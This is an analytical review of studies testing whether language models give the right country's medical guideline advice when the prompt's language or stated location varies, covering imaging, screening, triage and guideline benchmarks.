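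By default, the models' answers on these cases therefore match the American guideline. Google's study of paired cases couldn't establish this because every prompt stated a location. The match doesn't prove that the models were drawing on the American guideline, because each case compares the American recommendation with only one other, and the American one may also be the usual choice in many other countries. When the prompt told o3 to use the American guideline by name, its answers matched that guideline in 23 cases, four fewer than when the prompt named no guideline. Chance could explain the drop, but it would be unexpected if o3 had already been following the American guideline.

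Bazerbachi and colleagues think the cause is "almost certainly" an imbalance in the training text. They point out that 93% of an earlier GPT model's training text was in English, and that American research dominates the medical literature. The French and Chinese models gave similar results, which suggests a shared cause rather than the choices of American engineers. But companies keep their training data confidential, and the experiment could not test this explanation against the simpler one that the American recommendation is often the most common.

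### Naming the guideline is not enough

In the second arm, the prompt ended with an instruction such as "Answer using the New Orleans Head CT Criteria guideline." Even then, the models matched the non-American guideline in only 9 to 11 of 30 cases, compared with 23 to 26 for the American one.

So in most of these cases, the models went wrong either because they didn't know the foreign guideline well enough to apply it or because they knew it and gave the American answer anyway, not because they failed to work out the country. The web search results support the first explanation, at least for o3, which went from 11 correct answers on the non-American guidelines to 24 once it could look them up. Mistral went from 9 to 19. DeepSeek went from 9 to 15, which the article doesn't count as an improvement.

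Search helped far more here than it did on the International cases in Google's study. One likely reason is that the Lille prompts named a document to look for, whereas the Gemini models were given only a location. Some of the gain could also come from a change of product. The Lille team sent the first two sets of prompts through programming interfaces, but ran the search and PDF arms on the companies' public websites, which may have had better search tools and may also have given the model an estimate of the user's location.

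The models followed each country's guideline best when its text was attached. Their combined success rates for the two guidelines were then high enough to leave little doubt that they switched answers. Assuming no answer can satisfy both guidelines, o3 switched correctly in 27 of the 30 cases, DeepSeek in 24 to 26, and Mistral in 22 to 24. With only the guideline's name, the same calculation gives 4 to 11 cases for o3, 5 to 9 for DeepSeek, and 3 to 9 for Mistral.

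The abstract overstates this result. It claims that the PDF restored accuracy to above 90% for all models, but only o3 exceeded 90% overall, at 95.0%. DeepSeek reached 90.0% and Mistral 86.7%. On the non-American guidelines alone, which matter most to a doctor in France, no model exceeded 90%, and Mistral reached 80.0%. The thesis makes the same claim with different numbers, but Mistral is again below 90%, at 88.8%. The thesis describes only 30 cases, yet its search and PDF results use 39 or 40 per group. The published article uses 30 throughout, so its figures are more reliable.

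The team later added MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. It did worse than the general models. When the prompt named no guideline, its English answers matched the American guideline in 19 cases and the other guideline in none. Its French answers matched the American guideline in 18 cases and the other in two. About a third of its answers matched neither. When the prompt named a non-American guideline, MedGemma followed it in one case in English and five in French. This difference of four cases is the study's only hint that asking in French helps a model recall a non-American guideline.

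### What the French result can show

Bazerbachi and colleagues conclude that asking in French "did not alter the pattern" of preference for American guidelines. The results support this, since a French doctor who relied on the language alone to get French advice would have received the American recommendation in at least 24 of the 30 cases. But the results don't show that the language had no effect.

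Thirty cases are too few to exclude a moderate effect of language. Mistral's American matches fell from 27 to 24, or 10 percentage points. Treating the English and French answers as separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval for that change from a rise of about 9 points to a fall of about 28. Because both languages used the same cases, a case-by-case comparison might narrow the interval, but the totals don't show which answers changed. All three models moved in the same direction, which is suggestive, but they answered the same 30 cases, so they aren't three independent experiments.

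An answer that stops matching the American guideline also does not necessarily match the French one instead, because it can match neither. This happened even among the main models in English. All three had exactly 27 American matches, but the article's test for differences between them gives p = 0.46. If each model's other three answers had all matched the rival guideline, the models would have had identical results and the test would have given p = 1, so at least one answer must have followed neither.

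The competing guideline was not always French, either. The article's main text lists five places of origin but doesn't give the number from France. When a case sets an American recommendation against a British one, a question in French gives no reason to prefer the British one. The French guideline might even agree with the American one, and then the right answer for a patient in Lille would count as American bias.

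Missing knowledge further limits how many answers the language could change. When a non-American guideline was named, the models could follow it in only about a third of cases. Suppose that 15 of the 30 competing recommendations were French and a model knew five of them. Only those five answers could move to the French guideline, even if the model took the language as a strong sign of France. A fall from 27 American matches to 24 might then mean that the language had changed three of the five answers it could change. The true share could be larger or smaller, but the fall would look just as small out of 30.

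Finally, no prompt said that the user was in France. French, like Spanish, is spoken in many countries, so a careful model might decline to guess which one applies. Without an arm that adds "I work in Lille" to the French prompt, the study can't distinguish a model that didn't infer the country from one that did but had no French guideline to offer.

The models are also old by now. All three general ones date from April 2025 or earlier. The much newer Gemini models in Google's study did change their answers for non-American patients in at least some cases. The Lille results on the effect of the question's language alone may no longer apply to current systems.

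### Bowel screening advice from four cities

*Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4.5 on bowel cancer screening and follow-up, using 54 cases that varied the patient's age and family history. In April 2025, four of the researchers entered the cases in English from Hamilton (Canada), London, Verona and Cluj-Napoca (Romania). The Italian and Romanian researchers then asked the same questions in their own languages. Each case had its own chat so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

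| Researcher's country | Language | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | English | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | English | 30 | 17 | 7 |
| Italy | English | 34 | 15 | 5 |
| Italy | Italian | 35 | 14 | 5 |
| Romania | English | 22 | 32 | 0 |
| Romania | Romanian | 22 | 32 | 0 |

The language made almost no difference to the scores. One case out of 54 changed between English and Italian, from partly correct to correct, and none changed between English and Romanian. The paper concludes that performance varied across countries and languages, but its results support this only for countries.

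It is unclear whether ChatGPT had any information about which country the question concerned. The methods section states that the prompts named no professional societies, to avoid bias, but not whether they named the country. If they didn't, ChatGPT could still have received the location from the app. If it had no location from either source, the four English rounds were the same experiment repeated.

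This uncertainty also affects what the language result means. The researcher in Verona asked in both languages from the same place. If the prompt or the app had already identified Italy, the Italian wording would have added little information, and one changed rating in 54 would be expected even from a model that uses language as a clue when it has no better one. If nothing had identified Italy, the same result would mean that ChatGPT did not use the most obvious clue to the country.

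The differences between countries are no easier to interpret, because the standard changed along with the location. Italy and Romania had no national guideline for some of the cases, particularly on how to manage polyps and when to repeat a test after treatment. For these, two colorectal surgeons from the relevant country judged whether the answer fitted accepted local practice and settled disagreements by discussion. This is a reasonable substitute, since doctors there have customary ways of treating such patients, but it makes the Italian score of 34 hard to compare with the British score of 30. Zeng and colleagues also describe Italian guidelines as more flexible, and a more flexible standard is easier to meet.

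The Romanian ratings show how much the judges can matter. The surgeons rated each of the last 24 cases "partly correct" in both English and Romanian, though 24 separate answers are seldom equally good. They may have given one verdict to a whole group of questions on which Romania has no formal guidance. If so, the ratings couldn't show whether language affected the answers, even if the answers had changed completely.

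An identical answer could also earn different ratings in different countries. On case 34, ChatGPT was rated wrong in Canada and the UK, partly right in Romania and right in Italy. It may have given four different recommendations, or it may have given the same one everywhere, which fully met only the Italian standard. We can't tell which from the ratings, because the researchers scored each answer only against the local standard. We also can't tell Canadian advice from American in the Canadian round, because the researchers judged those answers against North American guidelines as a group.

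Preparing the prompts may also have removed some useful behaviour. One author spent about 12 hours rewording them until ChatGPT reliably gave a precise recommendation instead of general information or a disclaimer. An answer such as "this depends on your country" would probably have looked like the vagueness the rewording was meant to remove.

### Why agreement between languages is the wrong measure

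A larger body of research tests whether models give the same medical answer in every language. XLingEval, a set of tests from 2023, is an early example, and a 2025 comparison of English, German, Turkish and Chinese answers took the same general approach. These studies can show that a model is less reliable in some languages, but they can't show whether it follows the right country's guideline, because they treat any difference between languages as an error.

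Bui and colleagues trace this assumption to the way researchers build the tests. Most multilingual medical benchmarks are translations of a test in one language, with a single set of correct answers. Two of them, MedExpQA and CasiMedicos, extend the Spanish medical licensing exam to four languages. If a question in that exam depends on a Spanish guideline, a model that gives the British answer to the English version loses the mark. (Whether answers ought to match across languages is itself in dispute.)

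A model that gives different advice in English and German may be less accurate in German, or it may have switched to a German guideline. Lower accuracy is a defect, while switching guidelines may be what the patient needs, but a consistency score doesn't distinguish them. A worse problem is that a model that gives American advice in every language would score as perfectly consistent. On the Lille cases, o3 matched the American guideline 27 times in English and 26 times in French, which a consistency test would probably treat as a success.

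Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, tested the first of those possibilities, that models perform worse in the second language. Physicians at Nantes University Hospital wrote 180 cases in French, each with one expected diagnosis, and translated them into English. Two physicians scored five models' answers on an 18-point scale covering the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. Four models did better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points on average. The fifth, o3, had a difference of only 0.08 points.

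The gaps between languages were mostly in the reasoning. Only Llama 3.1 405B had a clear gap in the accuracy of its final diagnosis, and it was only 0.11 points out of 3. The comparison for o3 is less informative than it seems, because its median score was the maximum of 18 in both languages and the two physicians agreed poorly on its answers. Harder cases might have shown a gap.

The Nantes and Lille studies both tested o3 and DeepSeek R1, so the Nantes results help a little in interpreting the French results from Lille. DeepSeek reasoned slightly worse in French at Nantes, so the two American matches it lost at Lille could be ordinary mistakes. This is less likely for o3, but o3 lost only one match, which hardly needs an explanation.

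The Nantes scores can't measure whether a model switches guidelines, and could even be lower if it does. The physicians gave credit for interpreting raw numbers correctly, such as recognising a systolic blood pressure above a threshold as hypertension. A model that classed a reading of 134 as hypertension in English but not in French would lose credit in one language, although each answer might suit a local doctor.

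Tests of drug doses have the same problem. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* compared German and English questions about doses for older patients with reduced kidney function. ChatGPT, Gemini and Scite, a research assistant, scored higher in English, while Copilot had the same median score in both languages. The score combines the correctness of the dose with qualities such as whether the references suit the question and whether the answer refers the user to a professional. Readers can't tell from a lower German total whether the dose was unsafe, followed another country's advice, or merely came with poor references.

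Scoring both languages against one standard works if doctors in both languages would accept that standard. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* tested ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on how people with diabetes should take their medicines while fasting. It compared the English and Arabic answers with a single international guideline written for this purpose. The share of fully correct answers was almost the same, 76.8% in English and 77.5% in Arabic. But 19 of 138 Arabic answers contained harmful or contradictory advice, compared with 11 of 138 in English. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064 for the effect of language on safety). If the difference is real, it can't be a switch to a legitimate local guideline, because the same standard applied to everyone. Errors can therefore differ between languages even when the rates of correct answers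 are similar, which would matter in the Italian and Romanian comparison too.

### When language does change the country a model assumes

The evidence that models treat language as a sign of place is better outside clinical guidelines. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven American and Chinese models 60 questions on topics such as taxes, employment rights, pensions and healthcare. The right answer depended on the country, but no question named one. They asked each question in English and Mandarin Chinese, with three versions of the background instructions, and labelled each of the 2,520 answers with the country it assumed.

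In Chinese, 53.3% of the answers assumed the user was in China. In English, the models more often gave American rules, compared several countries, or kept the answer general. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* varied both the language and the stated location, and found that language also shifted advice on emergency care.

These results suggest that models can use language as a clue to the country, so the small shift at Lille probably has a more specific explanation. The obvious one is lack of knowledge, since Chinese tax and pension rules appear in a great deal of Chinese text, whereas a French society's imaging protocol may appear in only a handful of documents. The type of question could also matter. A question about a pension is plainly about some country's system, but "Which scan does this patient need?" reads like a question with one answer worldwide. Chinese also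 points to a single country more strongly than French does. Wang and Suresh studied legal and administrative rules rather than treatment, so their figure can't replace the missing clinical one.

### Scoring a language against its own country's standard

To distinguish answers that reflect worse knowledge from answers that follow a different guideline, researchers need to score each answer against the standard of the country where its reader is likely to be. Multilingual evaluations have begun to move in this direction. *HealMed* (2026) gives its automated grader an expert-verified reference answer in the language of the question. The grader rates how closely the model's answer agrees with the reference and how likely the model's answer is to cause harm. Experts who check a reference answer in their own language may notice advice that doesn't fit local practice. But one reference per language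 isn't enough when countries that share the language follow different guidelines, and agreement with the reference doesn't show which guideline the model followed.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026) comes closer for Japan. It has two Japanese versions of 79 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. One version is a direct translation of the conversations and criteria. In the other, physicians checked and adapted them for use in Japan. Eighteen models, including seven with extra training on Japanese text, answered each conversation three times, and an automated grader that physicians had validated scored the answers under both versions.

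Of the 79 conversations, 44 are identical in the two versions, and only their criteria can differ. These 44 are useful here because any difference in score must come from the criteria or from random variation between answers. The other 35 conversations differ between versions, so a higher score might only mean that the question became easier.

Both versions are in Japanese, so the design measures how much a verdict depends on the standard, but not what happens when the language changes. To measure that, the researchers would have to ask the same questions in English, score all the answers against both Japanese and American criteria, and mark the cases on which the two countries' guidelines conflict. Of the 1,012 criteria that the two versions share, 772 have different wording, but the changes include new translations and ordinary edits as well as adaptations to Japan, so that number is a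 poor measure of how often the medicine itself differs.

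## An experiment that varies language and stated location together

Researchers have to vary language and country in the same experiment to separate their effects. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, a June 2026 preprint by Qi Han Wong, does part of this for one patient, one model and one decision, which is whether to send the patient to the emergency room.

The patient is 38 and has had a headache for two weeks that painkillers don't relieve, with blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. Wong wrote the description separately in English, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Arabic and gave each version to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The background instructions were always in English and required the model to return a diagnosis, a severity score from 1 to 10, and one of three actions: emergency room, doctor's appointment or self-care.

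Wong ran 15 versions of the prompt 30 times each, for 450 calls in total. Six versions gave only the symptoms. Six more added, in the language of the prompt, "Assume the patient is located in the United States." Two used the same sentence in English, with Tokyo or Mumbai in place of the United States. In the last version, Gemini translated the Japanese description into English and then assessed the translation. The table shows the share of runs in which the model recommended the emergency room.

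| Language of the prompt | No location | United States | Tokyo | Mumbai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Hindi | 0% | 73.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Japanese | 0% | 46.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Japanese, translated into English | 36.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

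Average severity scores stayed between 7.7 and 8.0 in all six languages.

### From language to country to advice

Wong proposes that the model infers a country from the language and bases its recommendation on that country's habits about where to seek care. Japanese suggests Japan, where patients usually go to a clinic first, and English suggests the United States, where fear of lawsuits makes doctors cautious. The model's stated reasoning never mentions a country, so Wong infers this explanation from the controls.

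The similar severity scores suggest that Gemini understood the symptoms in every language. The results from the translated prompt also suggest this, because the Japanese description, once translated into English, led to about as many emergency referrals as the English one. Gemini does recommend the emergency room in Japanese or Hindi when the stated location is American, so the zeros don't reflect a general tendency to avoid that recommendation in those languages.

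The best evidence that a stated location matters comes from a comparison missing from the preprint, between three English prompts that differ only in the place named. They produced 12 emergency referrals out of 30 for the United States, 2 out of 30 for Tokyo and none out of 30 for Mumbai. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.005 for the United States against Tokyo and about 0.0001 against Mumbai. The symptoms and extra sentence are otherwise the same, so the place name must account for the difference.

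Wong instead compares the English prompts with and without Tokyo, which gives weaker evidence. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (16.7% to 47.9% without Tokyo, 1.8% to 21.3% with it). Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and the same test gives p = 0.04, but one more emergency referral in the Tokyo arm would have raised that to 0.10.

The 30% baseline is also uncertain. A companion preprint, *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026), gave the same model the same symptoms in English for a patient of the same age and found a referral rate of 16.7%. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two baselines, which are 9 and 5 referrals out of 30. But the Tokyo result would be unremarkable compared with the lower one.

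### Stating the country did not cancel the language

Across the six prompts with an American location, the rate ranges from 40.0% in English to 96.7% in Chinese, and the intervals for those two are far apart. If language mattered only because it suggests a country, the six rates should be about the same, since every prompt already names the country.

The order of the languages also doesn't fit the chain. English was tied for the highest rate when no location was stated, but had the lowest when the location was American. Wong suggests that the rate rose only slightly in English because Gemini had already assumed an American patient. If so, the other languages should have risen only to roughly the English level, but four of them ended at least 30 points above it.

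Arabic is the clearest problem for the idea that Gemini infers a country from the language. When the prompt gave no location, the rate was 30% in both Arabic and English, and the preprint doesn't explain which country's habits would produce that figure in Arabic. If Gemini had inferred a country where people use emergency rooms about as readily as Americans do, adding the United States to the prompt should have changed little, as it did in English, but the Arabic rate tripled to 90%.

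The effects of location and language therefore depend on each other. Adding the American location raised the rate by 10 points in English, which could be chance, and by 47 to 77 points in the other languages. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that a Hindi prompt about a patient in the United States suggests a visitor or recent immigrant with no regular doctor, for whom the emergency room is a more natural choice.

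The interaction also complicates Wong's proposed remedies of putting the patient's country into the background instructions or having the system ask for it. Wong worries about a Hindi-speaking immigrant in San Francisco who never mentions the city and gets no emergency referrals. With the country stated, the model would send that patient to the emergency room in 73% of runs and an English speaker with the same symptoms in 40%, which reverses the disparity between them without removing it.

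### The missing arms

No arm pairs a language other than English with its own country. Japanese with Tokyo would be the most useful pairing to add, because the result Wong's chain implies is clear. If a Japanese prompt already makes Gemini assume Japan, naming Tokyo should leave the rate near zero. If the rate rose, some of the large increases in the other languages would probably come from adding a location sentence, regardless of the place named.

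That possibility is realistic because "Assume the patient is located in..." sounds like an exam question and implies that location should matter. In the English arms, the sentence didn't always raise the rate, but the experiment tested the other languages only with the American version. Col and Chan's "Unknown" field changed a model's answers without naming any place. A replication should include a sentence of similar length that names no place.

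The translation control shows that the Japanese wording carried enough information for an emergency referral, but not that Gemini left out the emergency room because it inferred that the patient was in Japan. Gemini might assess Japanese text differently for some other reason. For example, translation can change how urgent a message appears. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) reports that 51.5% of the scenarios a model labelled "Medium" in English were labelled "High" after translation into other languages.

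### Other explanations for the language effect

The companion preprint suggests one alternative. When Wong added a gender to the English prompt, Gemini recommended the emergency room in 33.3% of runs for a 38-year-old man and in none for a 38-year-old woman. It always diagnosed the woman with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that has no identifiable cause and mostly affects women of childbearing age. It was more likely to leave the cause of the pressure undetermined for the man.

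So one word about gender can produce the same zero as a Hindi or Japanese prompt. Hindi verbs often reveal the speaker's gender where English verbs don't, so the Hindi wording could have given Gemini information that the English left out. This explanation fits the Japanese result less well, because Japanese verbs don't mark gender. The preprint doesn't report whether the model's diagnoses varied by language. The model returned one in every run, so this could be checked without running the experiment again.

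The similar severity scores across languages also can't show that local habits are responsible for the differences in advice, because the score barely moves whatever changes the advice. In the companion experiment, Gemini's average severity stayed between 7.3 and 8.0 while its emergency referrals rose from 0% for younger women to 90% for 65-year-olds.

The script a language is written in can affect triage. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) compared health messages in five Indian languages and Nepali, written either in their native scripts or in the Latin alphabet, which many Indians use when typing on their phones. They translated the same 453 HealthBench prompts into both forms to keep the medical content constant. Among pairs where a model judged from the reasoning that both versions had been understood, the score for correct triage was 74.7% in English, 74.8% in the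 native scripts and 70.9% in the Latin alphabet. Switching to the Latin alphabet made the advice less accurate, although it gives little reason to assume a different country.

The matching results in English and the native scripts also suggest that Wong's result may depend on how much freedom the prompt gives the model. Khullar and colleagues defined each level of urgency and gave the models rules for choosing one. Wong's prompt let the model set the threshold for emergency care, so assumptions about local habits could affect its answer more.

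### Other studies that cross language with place

Wong's experiment appears to have no published independent replication. The closest comparison is *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* (Jia, Lam and Wang, 2026), a study of mental health advice that used all four combinations of English or Chinese with the United States or China. Jia, Lam and Wang gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who couldn't concentrate and had no energy, and asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to recommend a therapist. They ran each combination 100 times per model.

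ChatGPT gave an average of 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and the stated country made no significant difference. Both language and stated country affected DeepSeek's average. The averages below are calculated from the figures in the paper.

| DeepSeek's likelihood of recommending a therapist | China stated | United States stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 67 | 73 |
| Chinese | 36 | 56 |

Changing the country from China to the United States added about 20 points in Chinese but only 6 in English. In Wong's experiment, naming an American location also had more effect outside English. In both experiments, answers still differed between languages after the prompt named the country. The American setting made DeepSeek's Chinese and English answers more alike in one experiment but moved Gemini's further apart in the other.

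Jia, Lam and Wang told the models to answer like a person who grew up in the stated country, so the ratings may reflect how well a model imitates American or Chinese attitudes rather than how it would advise a patient. They also used only one short message. DeepSeek rated the friend's depression at exactly 40 in all 200 Chinese runs, which suggests that its ratings were not very sensitive.

In *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use*, Rakap, Gulboy and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 44 questions about autism. They asked in English from the United States, England and Türkiye, but in Turkish only from Türkiye. The study therefore includes Turkish speakers at home but none abroad, which is the opposite gap to Wong's. It also rated the answers for qualities such as accuracy and readability, which wouldn't show whether the advice followed a particular country's guidance.

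Żatuchin (2026) varied both language and location in a study of shopping advice, *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*. He asked ChatGPT, through internet connections in several countries, to recommend accounting software. A question in Turkish from Istanbul brought up Turkish products. The same question from Berlin brought up mostly German ones, though the answer was still in Turkish. An English question from Istanbul produced no Turkish product in six runs. Location decided which country's products appeared, but only when the language prompted the model to look for local ones. Project management software showed no such effect, perhaps because tax rules tie only accounting software to a country. Six runs per combination is very few, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company, Rankfor.AI, as well as a university.

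Some evidence supports the first step in Wong's chain, from language to country. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that the language of a request for advice changes the cultural context of the answer. But language does not reliably determine which country a model will assume. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions such as what the emergency phone number is, without naming a country. In 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared about 50% of the time, although it was valid in only about 26% of cases. In Spanish, the answers tended to be those for the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina. Wong's Spanish prompt may therefore have suggested several countries, including the one in the control.

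### Where to seek care is not a clinical guideline

Even if Wong's chain is right, it describes a care-seeking norm, the usual way patients in a country reach treatment. Wong named no guideline and set no correct answer for any country. *JHealthBench-L* makes the same distinction by listing care pathways separately from diagnostic standards among the things that vary by region.

Guidelines in two countries could both require a brain scan the same day, even if patients get the scan in different places. Advice to go to an emergency room in Ohio and a hospital clinic in Tokyo might then both be right, and the change in advice would not reflect a difference in guidelines. But "doctor's appointment" could also mean a visit in two weeks, which might be dangerous anywhere. Wong's three actions don't distinguish these possibilities. The model also classed each case as an emergency, urgent or routine,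 which would help, but the preprint doesn't report those results. In the companion preprint, many of the answers that recommended an appointment for women recommended an urgent one.

Wong also assesses the patient differently in the two preprints. In the one on language, Wong calls the symptoms ambiguous and considers a low emergency rate appropriate for someone in Tokyo. In the one on gender, Wong argues that the same symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. If they do, how quickly the patient sees a doctor matters more than where, and the language experiment didn't measure how quickly.

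### A result to replicate

Thirty runs of one prompt show how much Gemini's answer varies for that exact wording, but not how it would respond to another description of the same headache, or to chest pain. The confidence intervals cover only variation between runs of the same prompt. Wong wrote all six versions alone, and no doctor or native speaker checked that they were equivalent, so the effect of an oddly phrased sentence could be mistaken for an effect of the language. Changing the language of the imaging cases at Lille had little effect on the advice, which is another reason not to generalise from one patient.

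The English baseline also differs between language models. For the same 38-year-old with no stated gender or location, the companion preprint reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini recommended the emergency room in all 30 runs, while Gemini did so in 5. Stating an American location couldn't raise a rate of 100%, so a replication on those two models would need to use milder symptoms or look for languages and locations that lower the rate.

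Wong has released the code and prompts, and the original experiment needed only 450 calls, so a better version would be cheap to run. It would add the missing pairings of language and location, several wordings that native speakers have checked, and cases where the guidelines disagree, such as the patient with a blood pressure of 134/84.

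## Benchmarks of whether models know each country's guidelines

A model that never learned NICE's threshold for hypertension can't apply it to the patient in Leeds, even if the prompt names the city. Some of the failures to switch in the experiments above may therefore be due to missing knowledge. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this knowledge more directly. CPGBench covers guidelines from nine countries or regions, and HealthBench-BR covers those of Brazil's public health system. Neither can measure switching, because neither pairs a recommendation with a conflicting one from another country. But they give some idea of how much local knowledge a model could use if it identified the country.

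### How CPGBench turns guidelines into conversations

Tan and colleagues, at Microsoft Research Asia and several universities, released CPGBench in March 2026 with *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They collected 3,418 guideline documents from 2015 to August 2025 and used GPT-4o to extract 32,155 recommendations. Canada supplied 22.3% of the recommendations, the UK 21.7%, Germany 19.2%, the United States 13.3% and Australia 11.9%. The rest came from mainland China, Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and two international bodies, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility.

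DeepSeek-R1 then wrote one conversation between a patient and a doctor for each recommendation. It received the recommendation along with the guideline's title and country. It had to mark where the doctor applied the recommendation and include advice that fits the country's health system.

GPT-4o gives the tested model three scores for each conversation, judging its output against the original recommendation and guideline title. For detection, the model reads the whole conversation, without the marker, and lists the guideline recommendations in it. For source naming, it also gives the title of the guideline behind each recommendation. For adherence, the researchers cut the conversation just before the doctor's marked turn and let the model write the next reply with no further instructions.

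| Model | Detected the recommendation | Named the guideline | Adhered to the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1 7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

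Detection ranges from 71.1% to 89.6%, source naming from 3.6% to 29.7%, and adherence from 21.8% to 63.2%. All eight models date from August 2025 or earlier.

### Detection may be mostly reading

Detection is doubtful evidence that a model knows the guideline, because the recommendation is already in the text. A careful reader with no medical training could list the advice a doctor gives in a conversation. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, detected as many recommendations as GPT-5 but adhered to only about a third as many, which would be odd if detection measured medical knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, which had written the conversations, had the highest detection score. The drop from detection to adherence therefore may not be the gap between knowing and doing that Tan and colleagues describe.

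So part of the apparent gap between knowing guidelines and following them is probably due to models not knowing the guidelines. Adherence is the better measure of knowledge because the model has to supply the recommendation itself, but it can pass replies that don't show knowledge of the guideline and fail sensible ones. If the guideline advises against something, the judge's instructions give credit to any reply that doesn't suggest it. In one case, NICE recommended the drug tebentafusp for an eye cancer, and GPT-4o passed by mentioning immunotherapy in general. A sensible reply that deals with another of the patient's worries first will fail.

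Clinicians and medical students rated 600 replies to check the adherence scores given by the judge, GPT-4o. Their agreement with it was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure excludes the roughly 44% of replies that the human raters considered partial matches. Partial matches matter a great deal here because they would include replies that give the right drug but use another country's threshold.

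A reply can also match a guideline that wasn't in the model's training data. Tan and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4o's replies on guidelines published after the model's release. Some of the recommendations, such as a routine annual flu vaccination, had carried over from an earlier edition, and others were already in older literature. Similarly, a reply can match one country's guideline because another country's guideline makes the same recommendation. CPGBench doesn't mark the cases where countries' guidelines differ, so GPT-5's 63.2% may overstate its knowledge of country-specific recommendations.

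### Results by country and language

Detection varied little with the source of the guideline. The paper's variances correspond to standard deviations of about 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model, and every model stayed above 50% for every country and body. Adherence was generally lower than detection, regardless of the guideline's source.

The models' success at naming the source varied more. Most did best on guidelines from the UK, the United States and the WHO, while four of the eight didn't correctly name any from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility. GPT-5 named more titles than DeepSeek-R1 and the two Qwen models for most sources, but not for mainland China. Tan and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may have prepared their models better for Chinese guidelines.

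These comparisons are rough because the guideline documents differ in source and type. The British ones all come from NICE and include appraisals of single drugs and procedures, while the Canadian ones come from more than 20 organisations. The topics also differ. Preventive medicine, the specialty with the highest adherence, makes up 45% of the WHO's recommendations, so a set of guidelines can score well because of the topics it covers.

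The conversations are in English, German or Chinese, but the paper doesn't break down the results by language. A low score on a German guideline could therefore mean that the model doesn't know the guideline or that it works less well in German. Fifty-six clinicians, all licensed in China, reviewed 1,500 of the conversations in Chinese translation. They judged only the clinical logic, not how well the conversations suited the country, so nobody confirmed that a conversation based on a German guideline resembles a German consultation.

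### A recommendation without its country

GPT-5 detected 79.5% of the recommendations but named the source of only 29.7%. If it had learned many of them, the difference suggests that models store medical content without a reliable link to its source. This is plausible because health websites and textbooks often give a threshold without its source. A model trained on such text could learn both 130/80 and 140/90 as definitions of hypertension without learning which one Britain uses, in which case telling it that the patient lives in Leeds wouldn't help it choose between them.

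CPGBench supports this idea only weakly, because its test of naming the source requires the document's title, and a model could switch guidelines without knowing it. Most GPs in England could probably state NICE's threshold without reciting the guideline's title. An example in the judge's instructions rejects "Colposcopy Quality Improvement Committee national guidelines" for omitting "Delivery of Colposcopy Services", although the answer names the right committee, which would be enough for switching.

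The test also has models identify the source of a recommendation, but to switch guidelines they have to get from a country to its recommendation. The Lille prompts that named a guideline tested the direction needed for switching, and the three general models matched the non-American guideline in only about a third of cases. The weakness therefore isn't confined to remembering titles, although those prompts can't show whether the models don't know the recommendation or don't connect it to the guideline.

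Researchers could test whether a model links recommendations to countries by showing it two that conflict and asking which country each belongs to. If the model matches them correctly but still gives a patient in Leeds the American recommendation, it has the link but isn't applying it. If it can't match them, the link is missing, and more British medical text would help only if the text made clear which country the advice came from.

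### What models know of Brazil's guidelines

Brazil is a good place to test whether models know a country's guidelines, because its Ministry of Health publishes official ones that managers in the public health system must follow. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected all 178 guidelines available in March 2026 and built two tests from them.

HealthBench-BR consists of 1,780 statements to mark as true or false, and is not a version of OpenAI's HealthBench. GPT-5.2 wrote the statements in pairs, one faithful to the guideline and the other with a changed detail, such as a dose or how often to monitor the patient. The second test, PCDT-QA, has 890 open questions, and GPT-4.1 grades each answer against a reference answer taken from the guideline. The table gives scores on the half of the guidelines reserved for testing.

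| System | True or false | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.6% | 70.3% |
| Google AI Overview, using web search | 70.5% | 77.3% |
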